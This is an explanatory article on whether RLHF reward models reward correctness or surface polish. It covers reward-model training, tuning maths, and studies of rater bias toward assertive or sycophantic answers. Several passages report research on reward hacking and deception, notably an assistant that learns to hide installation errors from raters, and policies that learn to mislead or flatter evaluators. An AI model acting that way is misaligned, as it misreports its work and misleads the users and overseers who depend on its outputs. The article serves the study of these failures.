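# Do learned reward signals track intended meaning or surface fluency?

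## How reward models are trained, and what fluency and faithfulness mean here

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use reward models to tune language models towards answers people like, because asking people about every answer produced in training would cost far too much. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model on them, and then tune the language model using the reward model's scores instead of further human judgements. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The scores could track how well a text reads, which people see at once when comparing two texts, or whether it is true or faithful to the document it summarises, which takes work to check.

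*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes three short answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, each scored by the same public reward model. The first correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, in which a system is in two states at once until someone observes it. It scored 4.48. The second is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a link between separate particles, which makes it wrong. It scored 4.47. The third keeps the error and adds a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". It scored highest, at 4.66.

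One example, picked to make a point, proves little. Liu and colleagues attribute the third answer's higher score to its length, which is plausible, but the extra words also add a new remark. This reward model can also score a correct fact well above a wrong one. Its documentation page, *URM LLaMa 3 8B*, gives its scores for two answers to a question about the date of the first Olympic Games: 3.67 for "April 1896", which is correct, and 2.50 for "April 1892". In the cat example, the wrong word lowered the score strikingly little, and adding a few more words was enough to offset the drop.

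### From preference pairs to a score

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these answers. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which the rater preferred, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To make the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the model to output one number instead.

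What connects pairs to numbers is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

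where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a rater picks one response over the other. Training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. When the two scores are level, the loss is 0.69. A two-point lead for the preferred response brings it down to 0.13, and a two-point lead for the rejected one drives it up to 2.13, so the pairs that the model has in the wrong order push hardest on its parameters.

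The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of those scores changes nothing. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response with score 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response with score 2 on another. The loss also doesn't include the rater's reasons. If a rater chose a response because it was accurate, and it was also longer, training on that pair rewards both accuracy and length.

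This training method is still in use. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of methods for handling uncertainty in language models, treats the reward model as the cornerstone of RLHF, and the baselines in *AdaJudge* (2026) include a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 preference pairs in a Bradley-Terry setup.

On this reading, the cat scores predict how often raters would choose one answer over another. The correct answer scores 0.01 higher than the answer with one wrong word, and σ(0.01) is about 0.50, so raters would choose each about equally often. It scores 0.18 lower than the long wrong answer, and σ(−0.18) is about 0.46, so about 46% of raters would choose the correct answer. For the Olympic dates, the same calculation predicts that about 76% would choose the right year.

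These probabilities are only illustrative, because this reward model's final training did not use preference pairs. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model predicts the five ratings and adds them up with preset weights of 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, respectively. A full point of correctness therefore adds 0.74 to the score, and substituting "entanglement" lowered the score by about a hundredth of that. Verbosity lowers the score, yet the third answer, which is wrong and longer, scored 0.19 above the second. Its closing phrase must have raised the other predicted ratings by enough to outweigh any verbosity penalty.

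### From a score to a tuned model

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws N responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. Suppose the language model is equally likely to give each of the three cat answers. With four draws, the long wrong answer appears at least once, and is therefore selected, 80% of the time. With sixteen draws, this rises to 99.8%. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.18 has the same effect as a lead of 5.

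Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this would carry the policy into kinds of text that no rater ever saw, where the scores may mean nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the policy maximises

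$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for diverging from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

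The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the three cat answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 gives the long wrong answer 38% of the probability, slightly more than its original third. A β of 0.1 gives it 76% and the correct answer 13%. The reward difference of 0.18 between these two answers predicts a nearly even split among raters, but it makes the policy strongly favor the wrong answer when the penalty is weak. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.003 in their PPO run, though on rescaled scores and for only 64 training steps, which presumably left the policy well short of the optimum.

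Researchers also use KL divergence to measure optimisation pressure, which lets them compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning. The usual formula for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.6 for four draws and 1.8 for sixteen. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can greatly overstate the true divergence. If a model has just two equally likely responses to a prompt, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N rises. Plots that use the formula for their horizontal axis may therefore be misleading for prompts with few plausible answers.

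Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round, so that it expresses the score through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to that prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and steadier training. DPO still learns a reward, the log ratio in the formula, and Liu and colleagues test DPO-trained models as reward models on that basis. DPO also uses the same preference pairs, which reflect whatever the raters happened to reward.

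The other substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. It can label the pairs in place of human raters, following a written rubric, or give grades that serve as the reward. Researchers also use judges to evaluate the finished model. Lou and colleagues used GPT-4 this way. They ran every comparison twice, with the order of the two responses swapped, because judges tend to favour one position over the other, which is a preference about presentation rather than quality.

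### What a response can be true to

"Intended meaning" can refer to a source text, the request or the facts, and a response can be faithful to one but not another.

If a news article never gives a politician's age and a summary says she is 54, the summary is unfaithful to the article, even if she is 54. A summary that repeats a wrong date from the article is faithful but false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes between distorting what the source contains ("intrinsic" hallucination) and adding information that can't be inferred from it ("extrinsic" hallucination). More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study had at least one of these problems, though the systems it tested are long out of date. Over 90% of the extrinsic additions were also factually wrong. The few that were correct complicate reward design, because true additions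 from outside the source may improve a summary, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes.

Faithfulness to the request is a different standard from accuracy. One of the InstructGPT examples is an instruction to answer in two paragraphs or less, which five accurate paragraphs would violate. Users also leave some of what they want unstated. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer what the user wanted, but acknowledge that the labelers, who had not written most of the prompts, could infer wrongly.

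The cat example is a case of factual correctness. There was no source document, and all three answers address the question, but two of them contradict physics.

Here, faithfulness means agreement with the source or the request, and factuality means agreement with the world. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement with source, request and world separately. InstructGPT made up information absent from the input about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarisation. It also followed explicit constraints more often, and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. So tuning on human preferences can move a model towards intended meaning on all three measures. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reward model, since InstructGPT was also trained on the contractors' written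 demonstrations and GPT-3 was not.

### Why fluency has to mean more than grammar

The ordinary sense of fluency, grammatical and coherent text, is now too narrow to describe what might mislead a reward model. In HelpSteer2 the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the dataset's predecessor, and Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for the stronger models. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence does little to distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Consistent with this, the correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 between the two datasets, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

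Other features of wording still vary a great deal. HelpSteer2 responses averaged 1,493 characters, with a standard deviation of 1,066. One model answers in plain prose, another in bullet points under headings. Technical vocabulary and confidence of tone also vary independently of whether the answer is right. Surface fluency here means any feature of wording that can change while the content stays the same, including all of these as well as smoothness, the older sense of fluency.

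The last condition matters most, because none of these features is always superficial. A longer answer often says more. A numbered list may be the clearest way to set out a procedure, and sometimes the user asked for one. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores on average, the reason may be that they contain more of what people wanted. To show that it responds to length itself, we have to vary the length while holding the content fixed. The cat answers don't quite do this, since the third adds a thought as well as words.

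### Three rewards and two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are all loosely called "the reward". The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, and determining it may take several experts with no time limit. The human rating is given by one person with limited time. The proxy reward is the score from a model trained to imitate such ratings, and it is the only one of the three that the policy receives during training.

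Rater error separates the human rating from the true reward. For example, a reader in a hurry may not notice that the cat answer says "entanglement". Learning error then separates the proxy from the human rating, since raters may have preferred certain answers for their accuracy while the reward model picked up on their length. Wen and colleagues use question answering to trace how the first error feeds into the second. If rhetoric sways human judges, a reward model trained on their ratings probably favors it too, and a policy trained against that model can learn to produce it. People will then approve of the policy's answers more often, whether or not the answers have improved.

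Their programming task gives a rough measure of how closely a proxy and actual correctness each match human verdicts. The proxy was a hand-written imitation of how people check code, and it passed any program that got through the two simplest tests. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

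The usual measure of a learned reward model is accuracy, the share of fresh preference pairs that it puts in the same order as the rater. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum at 60 to 75%. Agreement between humans is in the same range, as the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. By this measure, a reward model predicts a labeler's preferences about as well as another labeler would. But accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Two labelers may disagree because their tastes differ or their attention lapses, and such differences largely cancel out over many pairs. A reward model that errs just as often, but always in favour of the longer answer, has the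 same accuracy, yet a policy trained on it can exploit the bias by writing longer answers.

Whether human evaluation can catch a reward model's mistake depends on whether the raters share it. If a policy exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, its outputs score well but look bad to a person checking them, who can reject them. If the raters make the same mistake, the human evaluation improves along with the score. Labels can also fail to reflect the intended goal even when raters make no mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because, they said, this was what they really cared about.

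## What theory says a learned reward will track

Even if raters never made mistakes and a developer could collect unlimited preference pairs, many different reward functions would fit the data. Some of the differences between them are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove, for example, that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. According to the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the differences matter when two rewards that fit the same data lead to different results in use.

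### When polish and quality occur together

Surface features can create the harmful kind of ambiguity. Suppose that in every pair, the preferred response is correct and has bullet points, while the rejected one is wrong and has none. A reward that gives 2 points for correctness, one that gives 2 for bullet points, and one that gives 1 for each all put the preferred response two points ahead, so they have the same loss. But a wrong answer with bullet points would score 0 under the first reward, 2 under the second and 1 under the third. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, where you can't tell from the choices alone whether size or colour mattered.

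*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that the features can be separated only if the data includes every combination of them. Ordinary preference data often barely meets this condition. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so raters seldom see a short one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested the effect of a strong but imperfect correlation between two features. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, and generated preference labels from a known reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two in the training data. On test pairs with the same correlation as the training pairs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs where the two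 qualities pulled in opposite directions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% over the same range. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, which is within the range they tested.

Neither of these qualities is a surface feature, so the figures don't measure how much reward models confuse fluency with truth. They show that the usual accuracy measure can miss this kind of confusion, because new pairs from the same source contain the same correlation. More data would help here only because the features were not perfectly correlated.

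Who writes the prompts can also mislead a reward model. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon in the answers they receive. A reward model that has no information about the rater may learn to reward jargon in general.

Varying the style of responses independently of their content would make it possible to tell which one the reward depends on. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a version of this claim. Data from several sufficiently varied settings can isolate the factor that determines the reward, provided that the settings differ only in the spurious feature. The proof assumes that the spurious feature has no effect on the reward once the relevant factor is known. That assumption fails if raters like polish, because polish is then one of the causes of their choices, and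 better data would only measure that preference more accurately.

### How tuning multiplies a gap in reward

Even a modest taste for polish can have a large effect on the tuned model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the one that DPO also uses. Write t for 1/β, the strength of the tilt towards high-scoring responses. The optimal policy is then

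$$\pi_t(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)},\qquad Z_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

Let g be any bounded measurement of a response, such as 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. After tuning, the average of g is the starting model's average of g times the exponential weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the average before tuning gives Shapira and colleagues' main result:

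$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{t r}\big)}{Z_t}$$

The covariance is positive when responses with high g also tend to have high weight. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's responses that show it get more weight from the reward, on average, than those that don't. The paper is about sycophancy, but its derivation also applies if g marks answers that are polished and wrong.

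For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting share p, the change simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z_t}$$

where m₁ is the average weight of responses that show the behaviour and m₀ the average weight of those that don't.

Take a model that gives a plain correct answer 60% of the time and a polished wrong one 40% of the time. The reward model scores the correct answers 1.0 and the wrong ones 1.5. At a tilt strength of 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.48, so the share of wrong answers becomes

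$$\frac{0.4\times 4.48}{0.4\times 4.48+0.6\times 2.72}\approx 0.52$$

At a tilt strength of 4, the wrong share reaches 83%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means raters prefer the polished wrong answer only 62% of the time. If the two scores are swapped, the same mechanism favours accuracy, and the wrong share drops to 29% at a tilt strength of 1 and 8% at 4.

When the tilt is weak, the direction of change depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. The size of the change is roughly t × p(1 − p) × the gap in means, which gives 12 percentage points for the example at a tilt strength of 1, very close to the exact answer. p(1 − p) is small when the starting model nearly always answers correctly, but a large tilt can still add many errors. With the same scores, a model that is wrong 1% of the time would be wrong 1.6% of the time at a tilt strength of 1 and 7% at 4. Shapira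 and colleagues' claim that a small p(1 − p) effectively eliminates the amplification is therefore too strong when the tilt is large.

Under a stronger tilt, a policy can shift towards wrong answers even when correct answers have the higher mean reward, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of change reverses as the tilt grows. In an adapted version of their case, every correct answer scores 1, one in twenty wrong answers scores 5, and the other wrong answers score 0, so wrong answers average only 0.25. With the same 60/40 split, a tilt strength of 0.1 reduces the share of wrong answers slightly, from 40% to 38%, but a tilt strength of 1 raises it to 67%.

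Best-of-N follows a similar formula, in which the change in g is N times the covariance of g with U^(N−1). Here U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. In the original example, best-of-four returns a polished wrong answer 87% of the time. With the scores swapped, it returns one only when all four draws are wrong, about 3% of the time. The best-of-N formula is exact for the sampling procedure, whereas the exponential formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach.

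### From biased raters to a biased reward

The formulas so far take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace a gap in reward back to the raters by looking at mixed pairs, in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. They convert the probability that raters choose the response with the behaviour into log odds, then average over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right, a bias in the log odds still produces a gap in the same direction, provided the bias is large enough relative to the approximation error.

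Polished wrong answers can win most comparisons with correct ones and still have a lower mean reward, because log odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose that nine in ten polished wrong answers contain subtle errors and beat a correct answer 60% of the time, while the tenth contains a blatant error and wins only 1% of the time. Polished wrong answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correct answers. Tuning the policy on this reward still makes wrong answers more common, because it removes the errors that raters catch but increases the share of answers with errors they miss. If wrong answers start at 40%, a tilt strength of 1 raises them to 47% and a tilt strength of 4 raises them to 75%.

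Raters may favour agreement over a correction because they like a supportive answer or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, and that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic rewards.

Their experiments instead measure the gap in existing reward models. They took factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark and added pressure from the user. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher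 average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, while the corrections scored higher on the majority.

The team then ran best-of-N on a separate language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The team used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the responses, so this result is partly built in. But the sorting used responses from a different language model, so the difference between the two groups of prompts carried over from one model's responses to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO tuning than before, though this is a single comparison.

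The two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone. A preference for tone would still reward surface features at the expense of accuracy, but the experiment can't separate it from a preference for agreement.

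They also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Among all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. In the 60/40 example, the penalty on polished wrong answers is 0.5, equal to the gap between the scores. This returns the share of wrong answers to its original 40%, so the correction prevents harm but doesn't make the model more accurate.

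The minimal penalty also needs a detector for agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit and that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They leave empirical testing of the penalty to future work. Polished errors are harder to penalise because the detector would have to recognise wrong answers reliably, and a developer who had such a detector could have used it to reward correctness directly.

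### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters can't catch an error, however carefully they look, because they can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web, where users rate its answers without seeing the pages it read. An invented detail may then look the same to them as an accurate one.

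Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that limited observation worsens errors in learned rewards. Lang and colleagues work out what those errors encourage. In their model the policy has access to everything, while the rater sees only some of it, forms beliefs about the rest and judges by the expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF learns this apparent value. Call the policy's average true value J and its average apparent value J_obs. Then

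$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}=J+\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$$

where Ē⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened and Ē⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

A policy that is best by apparent value but not in truth has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the difference between its two error terms must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate its value more, underestimate it less, or both, provided that what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation", though its definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. They call the second "overjustification", meaning that the policy gives up real value to make its work look better.

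They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. In the first case, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A trusting rater assumes that no installation failed, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

The second case has the opposite problem. A successful installation produces no message by default, so silence may mean that it succeeded or that the assistant skipped the task. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to turn on verbose logging, even though the rater dislikes reading long logs. In simulations with an artificial rater, the policy switched at the calculated level of trust in the first case, and did so with four exceptions in the second.

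Lang and colleagues don't prove anything about prose specifically, but similar problems could arise there. A policy might hide a weak source by stating a guess with confidence, or add explanation and citations that a reader doesn't need. More suspicious raters would discourage the confident guessing but could encourage the unneeded additions. Switching to DPO wouldn't help, since the analysis extends to it.

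A developer who knows exactly what raters believe in each situation can sometimes correct for what they don't see by building those beliefs into the learning algorithm. In three of four small tests, this found the best policy where standard RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the successes to luck. The correction can't recover information that the ratings never contained. For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so their ratings determine only an average value for the two cases, and a reward that fits every rating perfectly could still favour suppression.

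### How far the theory carries over to real training

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Actual training adjusts one set of parameters shared by all prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that this sharing can change the outcome. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, using a checking program that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Because both answers earned the same reward, the exponential formula predicts that the wrong answers' share of accepted responses will stay at its starting value of about 13%.

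When the program accepted a different wrong answer on each question, the share of accepted wrong answers fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, that answer's share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. Rewarding an answer on one question made it more likely on others, while rejecting it elsewhere made it less likely. With training steps three times as large, the share of the universally accepted wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points.

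Polished writing can earn reward on almost any prompt, so it may resemble the error that the program accepted everywhere. If so, shared parameters would amplify polish more than the formula predicts. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues studied particular two-digit strings rather than a style of writing, and their reward came from a program rather than being learned from people.

The formula did better in *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained against visual reward models. It used the robots' behaviour before training to predict how training would change their rates of success and of handling the wrong object. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. But the predictions also required measurements of how each reward model scored each kind of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from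 Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists the question of when optimising a learned reward remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

For language models, the theory predicts which way a policy will tend to move, given whether polished errors score higher or lower than plain correct answers. It doesn't predict how often each case occurs. Shapira and colleagues' estimate of 30 to 40% is for agreement with users' mistakes, on selected prompts and three fairly small reward models, so it can't be used as the rate at which other reward models prefer fluent errors.

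## What human raters reward: studies of preference labels

Whether tuning makes polished errors more common depends on how raters choose between a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one. A preference label records the choice but not the reason for it, so researchers have to infer the reason. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people rate texts and another look for errors in them. They also varied the tone of the texts to see how the judgements changed.

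### Which errors lower a rating

The first study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including refusal of a reasonable request, repetition, factual error and "inconsistency", a form of unfaithfulness in which the text misrepresents the request or a document supplied with it. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

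Hosking and colleagues then fitted a Lasso regression, a method that drops weak predictors, to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the quality score. Six of the ten kinds remained in the model. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

Only about 1% of the texts contained grammar or spelling mistakes, too few to estimate their effect on ratings. The fact that these mistakes were dropped from the regression is therefore not evidence that raters ignore them. The study doesn't establish whether raters care more about correct language than about correct facts.

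The low weight on factual errors is also ambiguous. Raters may have noticed the errors and not minded, or they may have missed them. The error labels also came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64, where 1 is full agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), even though their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Unreliable labels tend to pull a regression weight towards zero, even when the errors matter to people.

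An attention check included some texts that answered a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then affects how they judge each specific fault. Looking for specific faults can also affect the overall judgement. When people had to check for errors before scoring quality, their scores correlated more closely with nearly every kind of error, but raters who only have to pick the better response are not asked to check first.

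### How confidence hides errors

The second study used 1,500 new outputs, which the models wrote under instructions that the crowdworkers never saw. Some instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Others asked for simple words suited to a child or an expert's technical language. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a text contains, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

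| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When models were instructed to write more assertively, Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors in the outputs, while crowdworkers found fewer. The rate at which the researchers reported inconsistency rose from 14.6% for cautious outputs to 19.3% for assertive ones, while the crowdworkers' rate fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would learn that assertive texts are more accurate. Technical language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

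These figures come from a small sample. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly, there were about 60 for each instruction, so Hosking and colleagues' rates for cautious and assertive text are based on roughly six and fourteen faulty outputs. They also concede that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions changed content as well as tone, and cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. For a question about how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious output disclaimed much knowledge of the drink and explained ordinary gin instead. But a difference in content doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed so much more in the assertive texts, unless the errors there were also harder to spot.

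Overall quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. Their wording makes this more likely, because they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a sound explanation is persuasive.

Their evidence about RLHF itself is weaker still, and they call it preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta tuned with reinforcement learning on human preferences, came across as more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. But the models also differed in size and training data. Cohere's Command 52B earned similar quality scores with less assertive text, so assertiveness and quality can vary separately.

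### How raters respond to hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) measured expressions of certainty and doubt separately in four preference datasets. "Strengtheners" such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. "Weakeners" such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. These results show a slight bias against doubt but no preference for claims of certainty. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so the results do not reflect only human choices.

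The bias was much larger in a public reward model whose training used these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about national capitals, with the opening words of an answer as the response. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Some of the discrepancy probably comes from the test, since raters never compared bare fragments such as "I think it's". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, cites later work that also found a bias towards high-certainty responses, both in a reward model and in a model trained with DPO.

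Raters may have had a good reason to mark hedged texts down. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine chat models, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the answers worded with certainty. If preference data follows the same pattern, raters who reject hedged texts will also tend to reject wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in preferred and rejected texts without accounting for accuracy, so their count can't rule out this explanation.

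Even if raters are right to distrust hedged answers, a policy can raise its score by keeping the guess and dropping the hedge, which removes a warning that readers would have used. In a trivia game with 25 American participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit claims of certainty. They chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English.

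Misplaced confidence also did more lasting harm than misplaced doubt. In one version of the game, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions and then expressed its confidence accurately. Players made the right decision in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% for players who had instead seen five needlessly hedged correct answers.

### Crowdworkers, experts and bad grammar

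Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a statement "processing fluency." Statements that are easy to read tend to seem truer than awkward ones. Something similar happens in speech. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar, who found that people view non-native speakers as less credible.

This doesn't carry over neatly to ratings of model outputs. In Hosking and colleagues' second study, raters gave slightly higher quality scores to complex texts than to texts in simple words, which suggests that ease of reading wasn't all that mattered.

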